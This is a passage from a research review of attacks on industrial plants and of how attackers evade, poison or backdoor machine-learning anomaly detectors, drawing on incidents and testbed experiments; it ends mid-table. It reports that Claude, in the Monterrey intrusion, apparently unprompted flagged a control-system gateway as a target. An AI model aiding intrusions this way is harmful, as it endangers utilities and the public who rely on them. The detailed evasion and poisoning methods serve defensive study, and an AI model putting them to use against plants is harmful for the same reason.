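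These attackers were capable and patient, but they had gaps in their knowledge. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they failed to connect to some of the motor drives, most likely because they had not learned how those drives were set up. Stopping a controller takes less knowledge than making it run a process badly. The report describes no false sensor readings. Its investigators think the attackers looked at the SCADA system at the end to see the effect of their attack.

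CERT Polska linked the attacks to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). Either way, a state was probably involved, which gives some support to the argument that states attack industrial systems, but not to the assumption that they already know everything about the target when they attack.

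In July 2026 a simpler kind of attack spread across the United States. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses on PLCs reachable from the internet, and the operators could no longer monitor or control them. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* reports attempts against at least 30 municipal systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, followed by similar reports from other states. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* cites CISA's count of more than 100 exposed systems that month.

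Some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation, as Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*. Utility officials said the water remained safe. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports suspicions that groups linked to Iran were responsible, but the US government had made no final public attribution. The attackers could lock an operator out of a pump controller without knowing what the pump was for.

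### Whether AI supplies the missing expertise

If process knowledge is the main thing most outsiders lack, an AI model that supplied it would let more of them do serious damage. The best evidence so far comes from Mexico, where Help Net Security reports that an unidentified attacker broke into nine government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. One target was Monterrey's water and drainage utility.

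According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the industrial security company Dragos found that Claude, unprompted, identified a gateway to the utility's control systems as a potentially critical target. It then looked for a route from the office network to the plant. The attacker also used AI to write and refine a 17,000-line program for stealing passwords and moving through networks. The attempt to reach the control systems failed, and Dragos found no sign of a break-in there. The models produced no new industrial attack techniques, but they made published ones much faster to use.

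Recognising that a gateway matters takes some knowledge of industrial networks, which the attacker may not have had. Damaging a compressor or a centrifuge takes a different kind of knowledge, about the physical process. The published findings do not show that either model explained how Monterrey's water treatment worked or what would break it. Help Net Security presents the case as the point at which the gap in expertise starts to close. That may turn out to be right, but this case demonstrates only faster computer intrusion.

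The failure doesn't show what AI can do now. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and the models available in late 2026 are far more capable. They can explain in general terms how a treatment process works, but an attacker also needs details of the particular plant, such as the size of a tank, what each signal in the historian refers to, and which safeguards the engineers have added. An intruder who had already stolen manuals and control programs could ask a model to help interpret them, which might shorten the work considerably. An AI model can't supply a detector's weights unless somebody gives it the file or enough data to build a substitute.

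### The cases side by side

In the table, "none shown" means that the public accounts don't show that the attacker had any such knowledge, though the attacker may have had it. "Not reported" means that the accounts don't mention a detector based on process data.

| Case | Attacker's position | Process knowledge | Knowledge of a detector | Access | Harm | Process-based detector in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
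| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Former site supervisor for the contractor | Detailed | None shown | Stolen radio and control equipment | 800,000 litres of sewage spilled | No |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Outsiders, probably states | Very detailed | None shown | Malware in the control system | Centrifuges damaged | Not reported |
| Post Rock, 2019 | Former employee | An operator's | None shown | Remote login that still worked | Plant shut down, one filter off | Not reported |
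| Discovery Bay, 2021 | Former technician for the operating contractor | Probably good | None shown | Remote access set up while employed | Main operating and monitoring software removed | Not reported |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | Unknown; possibly an employee's mistake | Unknown | None shown | Chemical dosing control | None; employee reversed the change | Not reported |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Outsiders | Little needed | None shown | Web control panel | Extra water for four hours, no injuries | Not reported |
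| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Outsiders, probably a state | Little needed | None shown | Site networks and control equipment | Contact with grid operator lost | Not reported |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Outsiders, probably a state | Some, from stolen information | None shown | Privileged accounts | Data theft; erasure blocked | Not reported |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Outsiders, probably a state | Some, after a week inside | None shown | PLCs and SCADA | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Not reported |
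| Monterrey, 2025–26 | Unidentified outsider using AI | None shown | None shown | Office network only | Data theft; none at the plant | Not reported |
| Israeli food producer, 2026 | Outsiders, attributed to Iran | Probably good | None shown | Refrigeration controls | Compressors destroyed | Not reported |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Outsiders, suspected links to Iran | Little needed | None shown | PLCs exposed to the internet | Loss of control, boil-water notices | Not reported |

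The most knowledgeable attackers in the table caused some of the worst physical damage, which is a reason to take process knowledge seriously. But knowledge and damage are only loosely related. Post Rock's former employee and the intruders at the smaller Polish plant both shut equipment down without needing to understand it in depth.

### Why nobody can say what share of attackers are insiders

Three of the 12 cases, or a quarter, involve people who had once worked at the plant or on its systems. This is not a reliable estimate of their share of all attacks, because these are prominent cases, and several are prominent because an insider or a state was involved. The share also depends on what counts as one incident. If each of the 100 or more systems targeted in July 2026 is counted separately, it falls below 3 per cent.

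A dependable figure would require a nearly complete list of incidents. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that no comprehensive public compilation existed even for water utilities, and it covered only disclosed and documented incidents. Operators choose what to disclose, and they may prefer to handle incidents involving employees privately.

Prosecutions distort the picture in the opposite direction by overrepresenting insiders, who are easier to catch. Police could search Boden's car and trace Travnichek's phone, but investigators may never identify someone who attacks a dam from abroad, or bring that person to court. Court records are therefore a good source on what insiders did, but not on how common they are.

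Operators also misjudge causes. The staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed an engineer's error, because a contractor was doing maintenance there that day, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other attacks. Without them, the stoppage might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake. An insider's sabotage is at least as easy to mistake for an accident, since the insider has a legitimate reason to be at the controls.

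### The missing case

None of these attackers is known to have used the learned parameters of a machine-learning detector, and no other public case appears to show an attacker doing so. The cases include hostile former insiders, a hostile outside developer and states that attack plants, but only argument supports the further assumption that an attacker who knows the plant also knows the detector.

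The absence of a case is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, mainly because an attacker can only evade a detector that exists. Maroochy had none, and the accounts of the other cases don't mention one. A successful evasion would also raise no alarm, so investigators would need some other reason to suspect false readings, and would then have to work out how the attacker chose them. The evidence may be gone by then. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers damaged the controller they had used as a gateway, and the staff deleted the PLCs' logs when they reset the machines to get the plant running.

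The absence of white-box cases from the public record proves little, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the record contains 20 attacks on plants, one plant in ten has a learned detector, a quarter of the attackers who face one use its stolen weights, and investigators discover and publish half of those cases. Each attack then has a chance of 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 1.25 per cent, of becoming a known white-box case. The chance that none of the 20 does is 0.9875²⁰, or about 78 per cent, even though white-box attacks are fairly common wherever they are possible.

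If every plant had a learned detector and the other figures stayed the same, the chance of finding no case among 20 attacks would fall to about 7 per cent. The absence of cases would then be good evidence that attackers rarely use stolen weights. To get that evidence, operators would have to install such detectors widely, and incident reports would have to record whether the plant had one and what the detector did during the attack.

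## How measured attacks change with the attacker's knowledge and access

No incident shows what an attacker gains from knowing a detector, so the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers usually take recordings of attacks on a testbed, alter the readings as an attacker might, and measure how much of the attack the detector still flags. The main comparisons date from 2019 to 2023, and many of the detectors in them are older. A January 2026 study repeats the comparison with newer neural networks on a physical testbed.

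### One detector, three attacks

Erba and colleagues attacked the same autoencoder in three ways in 2020. The replay attacker sends old readings from the same hour of the day. The black-box attacker uses recordings of normal operation to train a separate network, which turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The white-box attacker searches for false readings that a copy of the detector accepts.

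The table gives the detector's recall, so a lower figure means a better-hidden attack.

| Attack | BATADAL, all sensors | BATADAL, one PLC | WADI, all sensors | WADI, one PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Black-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| White-box | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

When the attacker controlled every sensor, knowing the detector gave no advantage over replaying old readings. Replay hid the BATADAL attacks completely and matched the white-box attack on WADI. The white-box attacker could also have sent old readings, as in Flatscher and colleagues' test, so the white-box result of 0.14 on BATADAL reflects the limit on how many tries the search was allowed.

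When the attacker controlled only the sensors wired to one PLC, the attacker's knowledge made a large difference on WADI. Replay hardly reduced recall, the black-box attack roughly halved it, and the white-box attack reduced it to 0.12. On BATADAL, all three attacks left recall at about the same level, so a copy of the detector gave the attacker almost no advantage. This is probably because sensors outside the attacker's control still showed the physical attack, and false values from that one PLC could not offset their readings.

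An operator may still hear an alarm at a recall of 0.12, and the average recall over all attacks does not show how many went completely undetected.

### Why old readings can give an attacker away

A complete replay gives the detector a real past state of the plant. The readings agree with one another because they come from the same moment, and an autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs them well. A partial replay mixes readings from two different days.

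Suppose the tank detector receives a live inflow reading and predicts that the level will rise by 2 centimetres a minute. The attacker replays only the level readings from the same hour yesterday, when the level was steady. The residual reaches 6 centimetres after three minutes and 10 after five, and the alarm sounds. If the attack was on another part of the plant and this tank was filling normally, the detector would not have raised an alarm without the replay.

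Erba and colleagues measured this effect by changing the number of sensors under the attacker's control. These are the recall figures for BATADAL, which has 43 signals:

| Signals controlled | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

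Recall was 0.60 without concealment. Replaying 25 signals made the attack much easier to detect. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases recall unless the attacker controls at least 95 per cent of the signals.

Some of the paper's own results are exceptions to that rule. Replaying three well-chosen WADI signals reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.40, and replaying one PLC's signals on BATADAL reduced it from 0.60 to 0.36. The choice of signals may also have put replay at a disadvantage. For the tests in the table, the replay attacker received the signals that the white-box attack had changed most often. Those signals are useful to an attacker who can calculate a new value for each, but they may not agree with one another when replayed. Signals from one PLC often describe the same piece of equipment, which may be why replaying them worked better than replaying any of the chosen sets of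 2 to 35 signals.

On WADI, the white-box attack reduced the detector's recall to 0.12 with only four of the 82 signals, and with 15 it did as well as with all 82. The black-box attack did not improve steadily with access. On BATADAL, it reduced recall to 0.24 with eight signals but only to 0.38 with 20. This attacker can't tell which changes the detector will notice, so changing more signals can make the attack less effective.

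### What the attacker has to see

Erba and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker who could read and change only the sensors of one PLC. Without readings from the rest of the plant, the attack was weaker, and the detector's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39 on BATADAL and from 0.36 to 0.45 on WADI. The attack still hid a good part of what the detector would otherwise have flagged.

They treat the white-box result as unaffected by this limit because the method does not use correlations between sensors. That is hard to accept for an attacker who has only a stolen copy of the detector, since the copy needs readings from the whole plant to calculate a score, and an intruder at one pumping station does not have them. The assumption holds only because their white-box attacker also knows the detector's current estimate of the plant's state. Some of the advantage attributed to knowledge in the table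 therefore depends on live access.

The black-box attacker also needs past readings, but not many. On BATADAL, the detector's recall was 0.22 when the attacker had 5 per cent of the normal data and 0.14 with all of it. On WADI, 5 per cent is about 16 hours of recordings, and recall was 0.24, lower and so better for the attacker than the 0.31 with the full 14 days. Erba and colleagues suggest that WADI is small and repetitive, so a network trained on less data generalises better. An appendix gives the WADI figure as 0.50, but also describes the attack as improving with less data. Erba's doctoral thesis, *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), which includes this work, repeats the figure of 0.24.

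A real eavesdropper might need to listen for longer than 18 days, which is about 5 per cent of BATADAL's year. The researchers drew their samples at random. If the samples were spread over the whole year, they covered both summer and winter demand. An intruder who listened for 18 days in a row would not have seen both.

### Guessing the wrong kind of detector

The black-box attack also worked on neural networks of other designs, so the attacker did not need to know which network the plant used. Erba and colleagues sent the same false BATADAL readings to two more detectors: an LSTM, which retains information from earlier readings, and a convolutional network, which detects local patterns. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional network.

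All three networks, however, compare readings with expected values and add up the errors. The thesis also describes a detector that works differently, which Erba built with Nils Ole Tippenhauer. One part calculates the tank levels from the other readings with a set of linear equations, and the other checks whether any signal varies less than it should. On BATADAL, using the black-box network to conceal attacks made this detector more likely to catch them, raising its recall from 0.61 to 0.96.

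Other simple attacks also fail when the attacker guesses the wrong kind of detector. Erba tested one that replays normal readings out of order, so that each set of readings is consistent but does not follow from the one before. On SWaT, this raised the recall of an equation-based detector from 0.69 to 0.996, but it lowered the recall of a detector that checks learned rules from 0.68 to 0.14. An attacker choosing between these methods would benefit from knowing what kind of detector the plant has, even without knowing its parameters.

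### White-box attacks on five other detectors

Most white-box research has used neural networks, partly because it is easy to calculate how a small change in the input affects a network's error. Rule checkers have no such error to reduce, since a rule is either broken or not. Erba and Tippenhauer got round this in 2023 by treating the distance between a reading and the value that the rule demands as an error. They then attacked five detectors on SWaT:

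- an autoregressive model, which predicts one sensor from its own recent values;
- a set of linear equations that predicts three tank levels;
- a support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal readings;
- PASAD, which learns one signal's normal pattern;
- SFIG, a checker whose rules come from past data.

The white-box figures below are for an attacker who changes readings only when the detector would otherwise correctly flag the attack.

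| Detector | Recall, no concealment | Recall, replay | Recall, white-box | Records changed, replay | Records changed, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0 | 541 | 74 |
| Linear equations | 0.69 | 0.004 | 0.046 | 53,863 | 37,385 |
| Support vector machine | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 53,897 | 34,187 |
| PASAD | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 53,859 | 24,842 |
| SFIG | 0.68 | 0 | 0.002 | 53,863 | 36,704 |

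With every signal available, replay matched or beat the white-box attack on three of the five detectors. The white-box attacker's main advantage was having to change less. They altered 31 to 86 per cent fewer records, because they could use a copy of the detector to tell when the true readings would pass anyway. Against the linear equations and SFIG, the white-box attack also changed only about three signals at a time, while replay changed 21 and 28 respectively.

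Erba concludes that an attacker needs to control only about three signals to defeat these two detectors. That is right for the linear equations, because the attack changes only the three tank levels that the equations predict. For SFIG, three is an average, and some records needed changes to seven of the 51 signals. Different rules may also involve different signals, so an attacker restricted to the same three throughout might fail whenever a rule involving a fourth was broken.

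### Hiding an attack from beginning to end

Zizzo and colleagues set a stricter test in 2019. They counted an attack as hidden only if the detector never raised an alarm, and they looked for the smallest number of signals needed to achieve this. Their LSTM detector monitored 26 signals on SWaT and detected 29 of 34 attacks.

The white-box attacker hid 27 of the 29 attacks and had to control 3.74 signals on average, while replay needed 10.26 and failed to hide six attacks. The white-box attacker also knew in advance how the plant would behave, apart from sensor noise, so it needed six or seven fewer signals because of what it knew about both the process and the detector.

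Falsifying a few signals can be enough to hide an attack because a false value also changes the detector's predictions for other sensors. In one SWaT attack meant to drain a tank, readings from four sensors triggered alarms. The attacker falsified only the tank's level, which changed the predictions for the other three sensors until their true readings no longer looked suspicious. Attacks that disturb more of the plant are harder to hide. In tests with continuous readings only, attacks that triggered alarms on fewer than six sensors needed 1.4 false signals on average, and those that triggered alarms on six or more needed 5.63.

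Zizzo and colleagues then trained a new detector and sent it the false data they had calculated for the old one. The attacker knew the training data, the network's design and the method for setting thresholds, but did not have the new weights. They call this black-box knowledge, although by most definitions it is grey-box. Of the 27 attacks that were hidden from the old detector, 15 stayed hidden from the new one. When the detector monitored only continuous readings, 18 of 23 stayed hidden.

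The weights mattered because many attacks were designed to stay just below the old threshold. Attacks that kept the residuals well below it were more likely to work on the new detector. An attacker who expects the operator to retrain could aim for a larger margin, but would probably have to control more signals. Retraining therefore offers some protection against a former developer, but less than the loss of 12 of the 27 attacks suggests, because none of the 27 was designed to work on a retrained detector.

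### Passing the rule checker as well

In 2021, Jia and colleagues gave their white-box attacker the strongest access of all, with control over both sensor readings and actuator states. On SWaT, the neural network's accuracy fell from 89.4 to 28.8 per cent, or to 39.6 per cent when the altered data also had to pass the plant's rule checker. On WADI, which had no rule checker, accuracy fell from 71.4 to 32.2 per cent. They summarise these results as an average reduction of over 50 per cent.

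Accuracy counts both false alarms and missed attacks, and most of this fall came from false alarms. Recall on SWaT fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, or to 0.76 when the data also had to pass the rule checker. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.96 to 0.12. This would help an attacker who wants operators to stop trusting the detector, but not one who wants to overflow a tank unnoticed.

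Smaller changes hid attacks better. When Jia and colleagues changed the sensor readings by 1 per cent and left the actuators alone, recall fell to 0.53. Even this figure isn't comparable with the recall reported by Erba and colleagues, because Jia and colleagues relabelled the records after altering them, partly by checking whether readings had left their permitted range. A large enough change could turn a normal record into an "attack", and flagging it then counted as a correct detection.

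The results on the rule checker are easier to interpret. An attacker who knew everything about the neural network but ignored the rule checker was caught on 88 per cent of the altered records. To get past both defences, the attacker needed to learn whether each altered record passed the rules.

### Three levels of knowledge on a mixing plant

*Baiting AI*, from January 2026, comes closer to testing the effect of knowledge alone, because the attacker's access stays the same throughout. The target is a testbed with an industrial PLC, two storage tanks and a mixing tank. The attacker can delay messages between the PLC and the equipment but does not falsify readings. Late commands make the valves work harder and spoil the mixture, and the attacker aims to keep this going for a long time without being noticed.

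Although the attack was black-box, the attacker learned when to cause delays by practising in a simulation that included substitute detectors. The researchers then tested the attack on five newly trained detectors, including a Transformer, under changed conditions.

| Knowledge | Recall, cautious attack | Recall, aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.69–0.70 | 0.70 |
| Grey-box | 0.28–0.37 | about 0.60 |
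| White-box | 0.001 or less | about 0.002 |

The table omits one grey-box recall for the aggressive attack, 0.294, because it conflicts with the precision and combined score published beside it, which imply a recall of about 0.59. The study's largest grey-box reduction in recall, 69 per cent, depends on the 0.294 figure, although the cautious attack reduced another detector's recall by 68 per cent.

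When the grey-box attacker tried to stay below the detector's limit, recall roughly halved. The same caution made almost no difference for the black-box attacker, because an attacker can't stay below a limit without some idea of where it is.

The sizes of these drops are less certain than their order. Recall was between 0.84 and 0.99 before the attacker tried to avoid detection, but those attacks used random delays, which may be easier to notice than well-timed ones. In the black-box tests, only about half of the alarms were correct. If attack and normal periods were equally common, the detectors also flagged nearly 70 per cent of normal operation and did little better than guessing. In the white-box tests, they flagged almost nothing, so false alarms must have almost disappeared too. Hiding an attack should not stop false alarms during normal operation, so the tests probably differed in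 more than the attacker's knowledge.

This experiment still supports the older results in one respect, because it shows that when an attacker has narrow access, knowing the detector can turn an attack that is usually flagged into one that almost never is. It does not show that attackers in 2026 generally need such knowledge. In the same year, Ud din and colleagues evaded five vehicle detectors using only recordings of normal driving.

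### When knowledge is worth more than access

An attacker who controls every signal gains little from knowing the detector, because a complete and consistent replay usually deceives it. Replay did not fully deceive some detectors, such as PASAD and the autoregressive model, but it still cut their recall to 0.10 or less.

Knowledge of the detector becomes valuable when the attacker controls only some of the signals and the others can still be made to look normal. On WADI, recall is 0.36 against a black-box attacker who controls one PLC. A copy of the detector would reduce it to 0.12, and control of every sensor would reduce it to 0.07 by replay. The copy may be the better target, because stealing one file could be far easier than breaking into the rest of the plant. On BATADAL, recall against the same attacker is 0.34. The copy would leave it unchanged, while control of every sensor would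 reduce it to 0.

The number of signals alone does not determine whether knowledge helps the attacker. With ten well-chosen signals on BATADAL, the white-box attack reached 0.22 and the black-box attack 0.35, so knowledge helped. An intruder who breaks into a pumping station gets whichever sensors are connected to it, rather than a chosen set. In the power grid that Pan and colleagues studied, the value of knowledge also depended on how many true measurements remained to contradict the false ones.

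The attacker also needs the right kind of access. In the earlier test that Zizzo and colleagues describe, full knowledge was not enough because the attacker could not send the detector and the PLC different data. An attacker who could change the readings after they passed the PLC would not have faced that problem.

In some plants, a few trustworthy sensors are more useful to an operator than a secret model. Suppose attackers can't falsify a flow meter whose reading depends on the tank level. They then have to keep any false level readings consistent with the meter, whether they are replaying old data or using a stolen detector. Keeping the detector's weights secret hinders only attackers who would use a stolen detector. But a trustworthy sensor helps only if the attack that matters changes its reading, and the experiments do not test choosing sensors on this basis in a working plant.

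### What a recording leaves out

Most of these figures come from recorded data, so the plant's behavior does not respond to the attacker's false data. This simplification is reasonable when the false data go only to the detector, but it is a serious problem when they also reach a PLC, as in the threat model of Jia and colleagues.

Suppose a PLC closes an inlet valve when the tank level reaches 800 millimetres. In the recording, the level is 805 and the valve has closed. If an attacker lowers the reported level by 1 per cent, to 797, the recorded valve stays closed, but a live PLC would keep it open and the tank would continue to fill. After a minute, the recording no longer describes the plant under attack, so the detector's response to the rest of it is little evidence of how it would respond to a live attack. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate whether their changes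 could lead to an attack that disables the plant.

Recordings also leave out how operators would respond to an alarm. An operator might stop the process after an alarm in the first minute, but a recorded attack runs to its end and every later minute still counts towards recall. Two detectors with the same recall could therefore be very different in practice if one flags the beginning of an attack and the other the end.

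The white-box attacker also has limited time. In the main tests by Erba and colleagues, calculating one set of false WADI readings took 0.60 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.41). New readings arrived every second, so some calculations would probably have finished too late. The black-box attacker's network needed about 5 milliseconds.

Researchers tried both attacks on the running WADI testbed, with readings every ten seconds. They interfered with the process in five ways. The system detected four of these without concealment and none with either kind of concealment. This shows that the calculations can keep up with a real process at that speed. But the attackers could change every signal, the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the network, and five cases are too few to compare the value of knowledge with that of access.

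*Baiting AI* goes further because its delays affected real valves and the process responded. However, the attack took place on a small testbed, without a shift of operators who might have questioned the incorrect mixture.

Not all of these omissions favour the attacker. Goh and colleagues did not choose the SWaT attacks for how easy they were to hide, but a real attacker could start by looking for physical damage that few sensors register. Evidence from Zizzo and colleagues suggests that such an attack may need only one or two false signals. Experiments that try to conceal the recorded attacks may therefore overestimate how much access a patient attacker needs.

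## Attackers who help to build or retrain the detector

In the experiments above, the detector was built and trained before the attacker became involved. An attacker with a stolen copy of the tank detector can work out which false levels will pass, but still has to keep each one close to the detector's prediction. Helping to train the detector would let the attacker influence that prediction.

The term "white box" describes what an attacker knows about a detector, so it does not cover the ability to influence how the detector is built or retrained. For example, a contractor who prepares the training files may change what the detector learns without ever seeing its weights.

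### Two people who could plant a backdoor

In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) name two attackers with this power. One is an insider, whom they liken to Boden, the Maroochy attacker, who alters the training data before the operator uses them. The other is a third party that trains the model and so fully controls it. Boden was a former employee of a contractor, so he resembles the third party at least as much as the insider. The third party is a realistic concern because vendors have to fit such a detector to each plant, using that plant's data.

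A dishonest vendor has simpler options than a backdoor, such as setting the threshold too high. An operator could discover a high threshold by running a few recorded attacks through the detector, but might not find a backdoor this way.

Ordinary poisoning makes a detector accept one planned attack. The attacker has to know in advance what readings the attack will produce, either by trying it out and risking an alarm or by using an accurate simulation of the plant. With a backdoor, the attacker can decide on the physical attack later, but has to send a chosen signal, called the trigger, during the attack.

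Walita and colleagues put a trigger into 2 to 20 per cent of an autoencoder's training records. The trigger was a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation. During the later attack, the attacker falsifies the pump and valve states that SCADA reports to the detector. The researchers tested the autoencoder on the 14 BATADAL attacks.

| Version of the backdoor | Mean recall over 14 attacks |
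|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| Random trigger, in extra training records | 0.45 |
| Random trigger, in existing training records | 0.48 |
| Trigger chosen by a search | 0.19 |
| Trigger limited to one PLC | 0.52 |

The average was 0.19, but results varied widely between attacks. The best version cut recall from 0.99 to 0.05 for one attack and to zero for two others, but only from 0.89 to 0.84 and 0.83 for another two. An attacker limited to one PLC gained very little.

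The paper's abstract also gives a fall in recall of 0.477, but the largest fall in the table is 0.39. The 0.477 appears to come from a separate test on selected attack records. The original detector flagged 0.999 of these records, and the detector with the best backdoor flagged 0.522 on average over repeated training runs. The 0.19 is less dependable than that average because it comes from the best results the researchers observed.

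Even without the trigger, the backdoor lowered the detector's recall on the ordinary BATADAL test data from 0.60 to about 0.47. Some of the fall from 0.58 to 0.19 is therefore probably due to the weaker detector rather than the trigger. An operator who trained a second detector on clean data might notice the difference, but a customer who has only the vendor's version has nothing to compare it with.

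White-box knowledge of the detector hardly helped this attacker. Triggers found with it left the detector with an average recall of 0.36 on the separate test, compared with 0.38 for triggers found with black-box knowledge. The attack depended instead on being able to change the training data and, later, the reported states of 12 pumps and valves.

With that access, the best backdoor did about as well on BATADAL as Erba and colleagues' white-box evasion with ten well-chosen signals. The attacker also doesn't have to calculate false readings during the attack. But the backdoor requires access twice, possibly years apart, which is a problem for a developer who has left in the meantime.

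An attacker who takes part in training can also get feedback. The attacker in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* may supply data during training and receive the model's error in return, and so could test changes before the detector is in use and anyone is watching for alarms.

### Poisoning through one sensor

An attacker can influence the training data without touching the training files if the operator retrains the detector on new readings. The white-box attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' paper does this from a single field sensor, without entering the protected network beyond the PLC.

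The operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to shift the readings gradually. The poisoning succeeds if the retrained detector raises no alarms during either the planned attack or normal operation.

These two conditions can conflict. Suppose the tank detector raises an alarm when the reported level is more than 5 centimetres from its prediction, and each retraining moves the prediction halfway towards the latest readings. An attacker who always reports 4 centimetres above the prediction raises the prediction by 2 centimetres each time. After two retrainings, the detector would accept a false level 9 centimetres too high and would still accept the true level. Hiding an error of 20 centimetres would take eight retrainings, after which the prediction would be 16 centimetres too high and the true level would set off the alarm. A neural network can learn different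 predictions for different states of the plant, so it limits the attacker less strictly, but the attacker still has to satisfy both conditions.

Kravchik and colleagues first tried this on synthetic signals made of linked sine waves. Larger attacks generally needed more false data, often several times as much as the original training set. In one test, the attacker needed 123 false samples, while the training set was only as long as ten of them. With unlimited time, the researchers could hide almost any attack, but they note that a real plant would change in the meantime and that operators might notice.

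On SWaT, they chose seven attacks that falsify a tank level. With the simpler of their two methods, they hid six in every configuration they tested, using between one and 39 false samples. The seventh, a slow fall in the reported level, was easy to hide at the usual threshold, but at half that threshold it succeeded only when the detector examined two readings at a time.

In the 2022 extension, Kravchik and colleagues also hid two BATADAL attacks and one WADI attack. The detectors all monitored only three or four signals. An attacker would have to keep more readings consistent to evade a detector that monitors dozens.

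### Why an earlier paper called the detectors robust

In February 2020, Kravchik and Shabtai had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog*, where they judged autoencoder detectors resilient to poisoning for all ten SWaT attacks they considered. They expected the full-size attacks to be impossible to hide, so they tried smaller versions and succeeded with four. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of these, and lowering the threshold stopped the fourth.

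The later papers neither cite this one nor explain the change. The number of signals can't fully explain it, because both detectors monitored the same four signals for two attacks on the raw-water tank. The earlier attempt failed on both attacks, even at a reduced size, and the later one succeeded.

The most likely reason is that the attacks were different. The earlier paper used recorded attacks, in which the falsified sensor often reported values far outside the range of the training data. In one recording, the reported level reached 1.814 on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1. For the later papers, the researchers recreated the attacks by altering normal training data, because the recordings did not contain the true levels.

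The earlier paper measures an attack's size by how far the false value lies outside the normal range, while the later ones measure how far it lies from the true value. An attack of size 1 in the later papers can therefore stay within the normal range. In both sets of synthetic tests, the larger attacks that succeeded were those that stayed within this range.

The later results are therefore compatible with the earlier ones. An attacker has a good chance of poisoning a small detector when the false reading is an unusually low level that the tank sometimes reaches, but may still fail when it is a level the plant has never produced. Kravchik and colleagues concluded that the detectors had "a certain inherent robustness", because so many attacks required long sequences of false data.

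### What a poisoner loses by knowing less

The 2022 extension tested, again with synthetic signals, whether poison calculated for one detector works on another. The poison often still worked when the operator's detector used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training). The published table shows 16 successes against the original detector. Of these, 13 (81 per cent) also succeeded with one alternative optimiser and nine (56 per cent) with the other. The text gives 40 and 28 per cent, apparently from counting each original success twice.

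The attacker could also be wrong about how many readings the detector examines at once. Poison designed for short sequences usually worked on a detector that examined longer ones, but poison designed for long sequences usually failed on shorter ones. The researchers added all the poison at once in these tests, without checking whether adding it would have raised an alarm, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

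Guessing the wrong kind of network hurt the attack much more. Poison designed for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack in all 70 attempts against a convolutional network. It reduced the residual by a similar amount, but not by enough. In evasion, by contrast, false readings made without access to the detector deceived three kinds of network. A former developer who remembers what type of network the plant uses would have an advantage in poisoning it, even after the weights had changed.

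### A plant that reacts

A running plant, unlike a recording, reacts to false readings that reach a PLC. Each reaction changes other readings that the detector checks, and may leave the process in a different state when the poisoner's next false reading arrives.

Kravchik and colleagues studied this with the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers use as a standard test. The attacker falsified one flow reading to try to force a shutdown without an early warning. The plant's controllers corrected small and medium errors. Large ones triggered a safety shutdown at once, which was too obvious for a stealthy attack.

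The poison could also cause a shutdown before the attacker was ready. To avoid this, the researchers trained two extra models on simulated attacks. The first predicted how the other readings would respond to a false value, and the second predicted whether the plant would shut down. For one of the four attacks, the shutdown model's data covered 19,537 simulated cases.

All four attacks succeeded with these models, using 4 to 11 false samples. The poisoned detector raised no alarms during three of them. In the fourth, alarms fell from 349 to 71, and the 71 came just before the shutdown, too late to help. Only the simpler poisoning method was usable, because the other gave unpredictable results on this plant.

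An attacker with an accurate simulator could poison a detector even when the plant reacts, but would need detailed knowledge of the process as well as the detector. Without a simulator, the attacker would have to experiment on the real plant, where a mistake could stop production and prompt an investigation.

### Attack records filed as normal

Someone who prepares training files does not have to worry about how the plant will react. In their August 2026 study, Ozbek and colleagues played their grey-box attacker and contaminated the SWaT training data for 11 detectors in three ways. They added random attack records labelled as normal, added the attack records that most resembled normal operation, or added noise to normal records. The number of affected records equalled 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training data.

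They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 0.88 | 0.44 |
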